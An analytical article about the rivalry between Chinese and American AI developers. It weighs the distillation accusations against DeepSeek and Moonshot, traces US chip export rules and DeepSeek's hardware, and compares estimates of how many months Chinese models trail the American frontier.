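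The dispute over Kimi K3 shows that an accusation of distillation can go well beyond the published evidence. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, of large-scale distillation. Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September OpenAI did accuse Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

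### How much of this concerns V3 and R1

Together, the allegations make it very likely that DeepSeek was using the outputs of American models on a large scale by 2026. They are much weaker evidence about V3 and R1. Anthropic's dated figures for DeepSeek come from July 2026, and OpenAI's memo was about R1's successor. OpenAI's accusation of January 2025 and the agencies' phrase "since at least late 2024" do cover the period when DeepSeek was finishing V3 and R1. But OpenAI gave no details in January 2025, and the agencies' phrase refers to all six companies.

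In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. If he meant the R1 paper, it doesn't support him, because the reasoning examples it describes came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them. An article in Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but copied answers can't explain why V3 was cheap to pre-train, since the saving came mostly from its mixture-of-experts design.

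R1-Zero is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, so it had no solutions from another model to imitate, and no outside model judged its work. Output from American models could have reached it only through its base model, V3. That output is unlikely to have included o1's reasoning, because V3's pre-training text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI then showed users only summaries of the reasoning. The web could have supplied ordinary step-by-step answers from older models, and these probably helped, like the other worked solutions in the pre-training text.

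DeepSeek also tested this by applying about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning a good deal in a model that has never seen o1's output. The experiment doesn't rule out that answers from older models helped, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

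Distillation could explain more of R1's performance than R1-Zero's, because R1's training included several hundred thousand written examples. But R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics exam. If outputs from American models were among those examples, they would have helped mainly with skills such as clear writing and following instructions, where R1 was far better than R1-Zero. DeepSeek's account of its training is convincing on mathematics, where the claim to have matched o1 is strongest.

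### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's small models provide a cleaner test of how much a follower gains by copying than the accusations do. The accusations can't show the gain, because nobody knows what the accused companies would have achieved without copying. To make the small models, DeepSeek took six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, much as it had trained R1-Zero.

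| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model outscored the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and DeepSeek considered distillation far more economical. But the distilled model scored below its teacher, R1, on every test. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the model trained by reinforcement learning and R1 on the AIME, but only 43% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge.

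Training on R1's solutions had an even greater advantage over reinforcement learning for smaller models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored 55.5%. A weak model seems to learn good reasoning much more easily from examples than by trial and error.

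Distillation can also make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, which DeepSeek called remarkable. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. Kratsios made a similar point about Chinese models in an April 2026 memo. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he argued that distillation lets foreign developers release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

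### How quickly others reproduced the results

Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley published TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's approach to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations, check them and start again, using less than $30 of computing. This confirmed that R1-Zero's approach could easily produce such behavior, but only in one simple game.

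A week after that, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *s1* that they had fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU hours, which would cost $14 at the rate DeepSeek assumed for the H800. The model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. To get the best results, the researchers made it work longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop too early. The solutions came from a Google reasoning model, so *s1* is better evidence of how cheap distillation is than of how easy it was to repeat R1's reinforcement learning.

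Matching DeepSeek's reinforcement learning result took longer, about eight weeks. In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that they had trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 50% on the 2024 AIME, against 47% for DeepSeek's version, in half as many steps. Their first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, had reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, and they had to make several changes to the method to close the gap. So even an experienced team with the published method still had research to do.

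Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, started the Open-R1 project in January 2025 to recreate the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May the project had a 7-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Hugging Face trained it on about 350,000 solutions generated by R1, so the project depended on access to R1.

None of these four projects matched R1. Their best AIME score was 23 points lower, they mostly trained for mathematics and programming, and none used a model close to V3's size. All four started from base models that Alibaba had spent heavily to train and then given away. The few dollars spent on TinyZero and *s1* therefore covered only the last step of training, much as the $294,000 for R1 excludes the cost of training V3.

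### Whether a follower that copies can take the lead

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News. The claim has some merit. A student model that learns to reproduce its teacher's answers gets no reward for finding better ones, and all of DeepSeek's distilled models scored below R1. A follower also can't copy a model before it can query it. After release, copying can begin almost at once. Anthropic wrote in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But by then the leader may have had the model for months and be well into training the next one.

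The leader can also make copying harder. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that companies which build on distillation may not keep their abilities as detection improves. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic's early results, reported in October, suggested new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A leader can also keep its best model from the public, though it then gives up most of the income from it.

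A company that distills another's model can still surpass it by doing its own research. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its small distilled models to keep the experiment simple, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, including ones the teacher model would have missed, so the student is no longer limited to the teacher's level. Moonshot made its own changes to Kimi K3's design and training, which it says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

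The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos model at hacking. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos to the general public, and it had seen no attempts to distil the versions it monitored. Z.ai may have copied other American models, as Anthropic alleges, but it apparently came close to Mythos without querying it.

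A follower saves the most while it is well behind, because the leader has already found a method or produced the answers for nearly everything the follower still has to learn. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to pay for more failed experiments of its own, as the leader has all along. The last few months of a gap may therefore be much harder to close than the first year.

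## Which chips DeepSeek had and which rules applied

A follower that has little left to copy has to run its own experiments, which requires chips. American rules had limited China's supply for more than two years when DeepSeek released V3. But the rules changed several times, and Nvidia kept designing new chips to comply with them. DeepSeek might therefore have legally bought a chip in the summer of 2023 that no one could legally ship to it in December 2024.

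| Date | American rules | DeepSeek's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No general limits on AI chips | High-Flyer buys about 10,000 A100s |
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 need a licence | |
| March 2023 | Nvidia introduces the H800, which needs none | Likely start of H800 purchases |
| October 2023 | H800 needs a licence | |
| December 2024 | New limits on memory chips and chip-making equipment | V3, trained on 2,048 H800s |
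| January 2025 | | R1, trained on 512 H800s |
| April to August 2025 | H20 needs a licence, which Washington first withholds and then grants | Reported failure to train on Huawei chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | |
| April 2026 | | V4, training chips undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | |
| December 2026 | | Huawei chips serve V4.1 Flash |

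### Why the H800 was legal

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second threshold made some sense, because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results.

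The H800 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links exempted it.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | NVLink speed (GB per second) | Score | Legal to sell to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | Until 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Never |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 15,824 | March to October 2023 |
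| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | Early 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Never |

The slower links between chips within a server held DeepSeek back less than the US government intended. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which depends on fast links, and the main bottleneck was the network between servers, which would have been the same with H100s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links, so a high arithmetic score was enough to require a licence. That ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H800 but full-speed NVLink, 96 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4 terabytes per second, according to Heise, a German technology news site.

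This made the H20 poor for training but good for serving (running a finished model for users). To produce each token, a chip reads the parameters it needs and the stored keys and values from memory, and does fairly little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is often the limit. Arithmetic matters more in pre-training, and matching the peak arithmetic speed of V3's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s.

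The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more types of chip-making equipment. It also put about 140 more companies under trade restrictions, but the H20 stayed on sale. The rule came 24 days before V3's release, when DeepSeek must already have done nearly all of the training.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

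The same thing happened with the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications one by one. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this change would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. The gap would shrink by a factor of about 6.7, which is also the ratio of the H200's arithmetic speed to the H20's.

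Few H200s reached China, though, this time mainly because Beijing moved to block them. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) describes a Chinese directive of January 2026 to block imports of the chip, and quotes Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirming in April that Nvidia had not sold any there. In July another Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

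Beijing let in the first H200 deliveries in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required each company to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US allowed it to buy. James puts the US limit at up to 100,000 chips per company, while Kumar and Sahu put it at 75,000. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

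Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either one of the figures is wrong, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold.

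### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in another country. The US government did not restrict this until 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

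"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million on the scale used in the chip table, or about 760 H100s. V3's 2,048 H800s score about 32 million, so the licence requirement would now apply if a Chinese company rented a cluster of that size abroad. The 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1 score about 8 million, which is below the limit.

The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. In early December 2026, the H200 was still eligible for a licence, but Nvidia was not shipping it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January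 2027, so the details could still change.

### What DeepSeek owned

The best-supported figures for DeepSeek's chip stock come from DeepSeek itself. Liang gave the number of A100s in his 2023 interview, when he had little reason to exaggerate it, and High-Flyer had bought them the year before the controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the 2,048 H800s. Outsiders haven't inspected that cluster, but its size fits the training time and speed that DeepSeek reported.

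Other estimates are much larger but have little evidence behind them. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, or 60,000 chips including A100s. According to Heise's account of the estimate, the 10,000 H100s in it came from unofficial resellers. If so, someone probably broke the export rules, because exporting the H100 to China has always required a licence.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips includes about 30,000 H20s, each with only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Together, the 50,000 chips would have the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, about half of what Wang claimed. The stock would still be far larger than the V3 cluster.

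In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published evidence, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in the answer.

Large-scale smuggling seems possible. Kumar and Sahu describe a March 2026 US indictment that accuses a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. But even if smuggling happened on that scale, DeepSeek wasn't necessarily one of the customers.

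### Training the later models

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working to get the trained model running on Ascend. DeepSeek did not confirm this.

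When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it did not say which chips it had trained the model on. Chris McGuire noted this change from the V3 paper in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), and wrote that American officials had asserted that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. Kumar and Sahu instead report a mixture of H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, citing "multiple sources" that they do not name.

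In November, the researcher Will DePue published better evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random-looking starting values, which can depend on the type of chip that generates them. Training changes these values but leaves traces of them in the published parameters. DePue searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce the traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. He confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and V4-Flash, a smaller version of V4.

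The method identifies the chip that created a model's starting values. DePue says this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the training also used Blackwell chips, since a developer could initialize a model on one type of chip and train it on another. But it would be odd to do this for six models at four companies. For V4-Flash at least, the result makes a run without any Blackwell chips look unlikely.

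A company can also use Blackwell chips without smuggling them. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens suggested that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In June, Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reported that American officials worried a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. The legality of such arrangements is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier remote access "contestable".

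### Serving on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has made much more visible progress in using Huawei chips to serve its models. It designed V4 to run well on Ascend chips from the start. Only the serving was demonstrably domestic, so Kumar and Sahu go too far when they call V4, on that basis, a transition to "a fully domestic Chinese stack". DeepSeek was short of chips even for serving. McGuire noted that it admitted in April that it could not offer V4 Pro, the largest version, to most customers.

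*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026) reports that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's and names manufacturing capacity as China's main short-term bottleneck. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies software that makes them useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

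On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the system already handled large-scale user traffic, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. On the Ascend 950DT, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the first token typically took 277 milliseconds to arrive, and the rest of the answer followed at 138 tokens per second.

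These are good speeds, but the length of the inputs makes the first figure look more impressive than it is. In long conversations, the system has already processed most of the input and can reuse the stored results. DeepSeek reported that it did this for 97.2% of the input, so a typical request contained only about 2,800 new tokens. DeepSeek didn't say what share of its total traffic runs on Ascend chips.

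The announcement is about serving models, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on Huawei chips. But moving users to Huawei's Ascend chips could help training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips for developing new models, according to a research note summarized in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

### The legal status of the chips behind V3 and R1

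DeepSeek reports using only H800s for the final training of V3 and R1. V3's training text runs to July 2024, so DeepSeek trained the model at least nine months after legal sales of the H800 ended. The rules did not require owners to give up chips they already had. The arguments over Blackwell and Huawei concern models released more than a year after R1.

DeepSeek has not published purchase records. Kumar and Sahu write that it trained R1 mainly on H800s stockpiled before the rules tightened, and Nvidia's statement of June 2025 is consistent with this. Buying them would have been easy enough, since High-Flyer had already bought about five times as many A100s in 2021. DeepSeek has given no full account of the chips it used for the many experiments before the final runs, and some of those experiments could have run on H100s if it had any.

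No published evidence shows that DeepSeek used illegally obtained chips in the final training run of either V3 or R1. American suppliers could sell H800s to China without a licence from March to October 2023, and 2,048 of them were enough to train both models.

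## How the gap has been measured since

By the broadest measures, the gap between the best Chinese models and the American frontier widened after R1 and then partly narrowed. The Chinese models were about four months behind when DeepSeek released R1, six to eight months behind by the following winter and spring, and about five months behind when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Meanwhile, several widely reported score gaps shrank to 3% or less.

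Informed estimates of the gap did not shrink either. In May 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, thought Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### Epoch AI's index

According to Epoch AI, most tests are useful for only one to three years before models solve nearly everything in them. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each test has a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise around that point). Epoch AI fits these values to all the published scores, which lets it compare models that were never run on the same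 test. On this scale, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which had been on sale since April.

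A newer Epoch AI comparison, covering January to May 2026, measures open-weight models against closed ones. This is a fairly good substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were four months behind on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

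The four-month figure is also generous to open models, because Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The average score gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024, 14 points a year.

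The same rate gives a rough lag for individual models. If the best American model came out $m$ months earlier and scores $g$ points more, then

$$\text{lag in months} = m + 12 \times \frac{g}{14}$$

The table applies this to four Chinese models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score from the first results that Epoch AI and Moonshot published (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The other scores are Epoch AI's.

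| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Best American model on general release | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 5.0 |

The differences between these lags are small compared with the uncertainty. Kimi K3's lag could be anywhere from about three to six and a half months, given scaling01's 90% range for its score. Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results come in, and its December figures for V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would make V3.2's lag 8.5 months instead of 6.4. So the table is poor evidence that the gap widened in 2025 and narrowed again in 2026, though it may have. It is better evidence that the lag has not been shrinking towards zero since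 R1.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

On 1 May 2026 NIST published CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released in April. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's statistical method comes from school examinations, where it helps to separate how good the students are from how hard the questions were. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

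$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 tests, giving each of five subjects equal weight. It then rescaled the abilities so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

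On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. On a task that V4 solves only one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed 58% of the time.

V4's 800 points put it close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The table gives the results on the nine tests that CAISI reported separately.

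| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
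| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Few of these rows appear to show a 12.5-to-1 advantage, partly because a test mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, which reduces the difference between their average scores.

Judged on the last six tests alone, V4 would be about as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February; V4 beat it on four of the six. On the first three, V4 was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and at least 33 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap depends heavily on those three tests.

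### Two months, three to six, or eight

DeepSeek's own paper on V4 put the model three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI also found that, on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for that paper, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Estimates of V4's lag therefore ranged from two to eight months, depending on who chose the tests and how they converted the scores into months.

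DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests, which a developer can do without cheating by training on many similar problems. This is harder with a held-out test, because the developer can't see the problems. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models in general seem to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. It adds that its own figures may therefore understate the gap.

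CAISI's two software tests allow a rough check. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times V4's. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, they were 4.5 times V4's. Tuning to public tests would produce this pattern, but V4 may also be worse at rewriting whole programs than at fixing bugs. The hacking test points towards the second explanation, since CAISI built it from exercises on a university's training platform and V4 did badly there too. V4's weak spots, like R1's, include work that a model has to carry through many steps by itself.

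CAISI's figure is open to several objections besides the agency's place in the Commerce Department. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI has kept private and had not yet fully described. The formula gives every model a single ability level, which fits V4 badly because V4 is near the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking. Hacking and abstract puzzles each get a fifth of the weight, and a user who wants help with physics could reasonably choose different weights. In CAISI's favor, it committed to its tests before it saw any results. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check its setup.

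The measured gap also depends on the date from which the months are counted. In Epoch AI's data, the American frontier hardly moved between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, the same month as V4, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. It was eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's, when an American model first clearly surpassed GPT-5's level.

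CAISI and Epoch AI placed the best Chinese models of April 2026 at nearly the same level, about equal to GPT-5 or a little above it. Much of their disagreement about the lag comes from how they count it. For V4, an estimate of two months is too short because it depends on tests that DeepSeek picked. An estimate of eight months is defensible but probably near the top of the reasonable range.

### How a narrow score gap can hide a long lag

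Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, tracks the score gap between the best American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a public ranking based on questions, puzzles and tasks. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fallen to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October it was 3%, down from 15% early in the year, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the lowest on record.

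The October figure came from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, which scored 81.1 and ranked sixth. The best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea took this to mean that DeepSeek's model was comparable with the leading American systems, though he warned that such rankings change.

A score gap can shrink a great deal while the lag stays the same. For example, suppose that on a test whose tasks are all equally hard, the leader triples its odds of success every six months and the follower makes the same progress six months later. The gap between their scores shrinks as both approach 100%, but the follower is still six months behind.

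| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 96.4% | 90% | 6.4 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 2.4 points | 6 months |

The follower is as many months behind as it was at the start of those two years. The score gap has narrowed only because the leader's score has little room left to rise on this test. Anyone who tracked only the score gap from month 6 would see it fall by nine tenths and expect the follower to catch up soon.

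By mid-2026, leading models scored so close together on GPQA Diamond that the test was little help in judging which was a half-year ahead. When it released Kimi K3, Moonshot AI reported scores of 93.5% for the new model, 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, an older Chinese model from Z.ai, scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by mathematicians. Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of those problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's data. Those models' odds of solving a problem were therefore about 14 times Kimi K3's.

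The ceiling's effect on LiveBench is harder to judge, but it probably explains only part of the gap's fall from 15% to 3%, because a top score of 83 leaves much more room than GPQA Diamond does. V4.1 Flash very likely did gain on the leaders in the skills LiveBench tests. But nobody can convert the 3% gap into months without knowing when an American model first scored 81, which might have been in the summer or the previous winter. CAISI does not appear to have evaluated V4.1 Flash, so there is no held-out result to compare with this one.

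Stanford's 2026 AI Index has a similar figure, a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Many people read this as near parity. Earlier editions compared ratings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, the percentage means little, because the zero point of such a rating is arbitrary. With ratings around 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, which would mean that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage on everyday requests, and it doesn't show how long the Chinese developer would need to match the American model on hard ones.

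### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. It is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. It immediately ranked first for front-end programming (the visible part of websites) on Code Arena, which bases its rankings on users' votes, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. According to The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking.

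The reaction to Kimi K3 resembled the reaction to R1 in January 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

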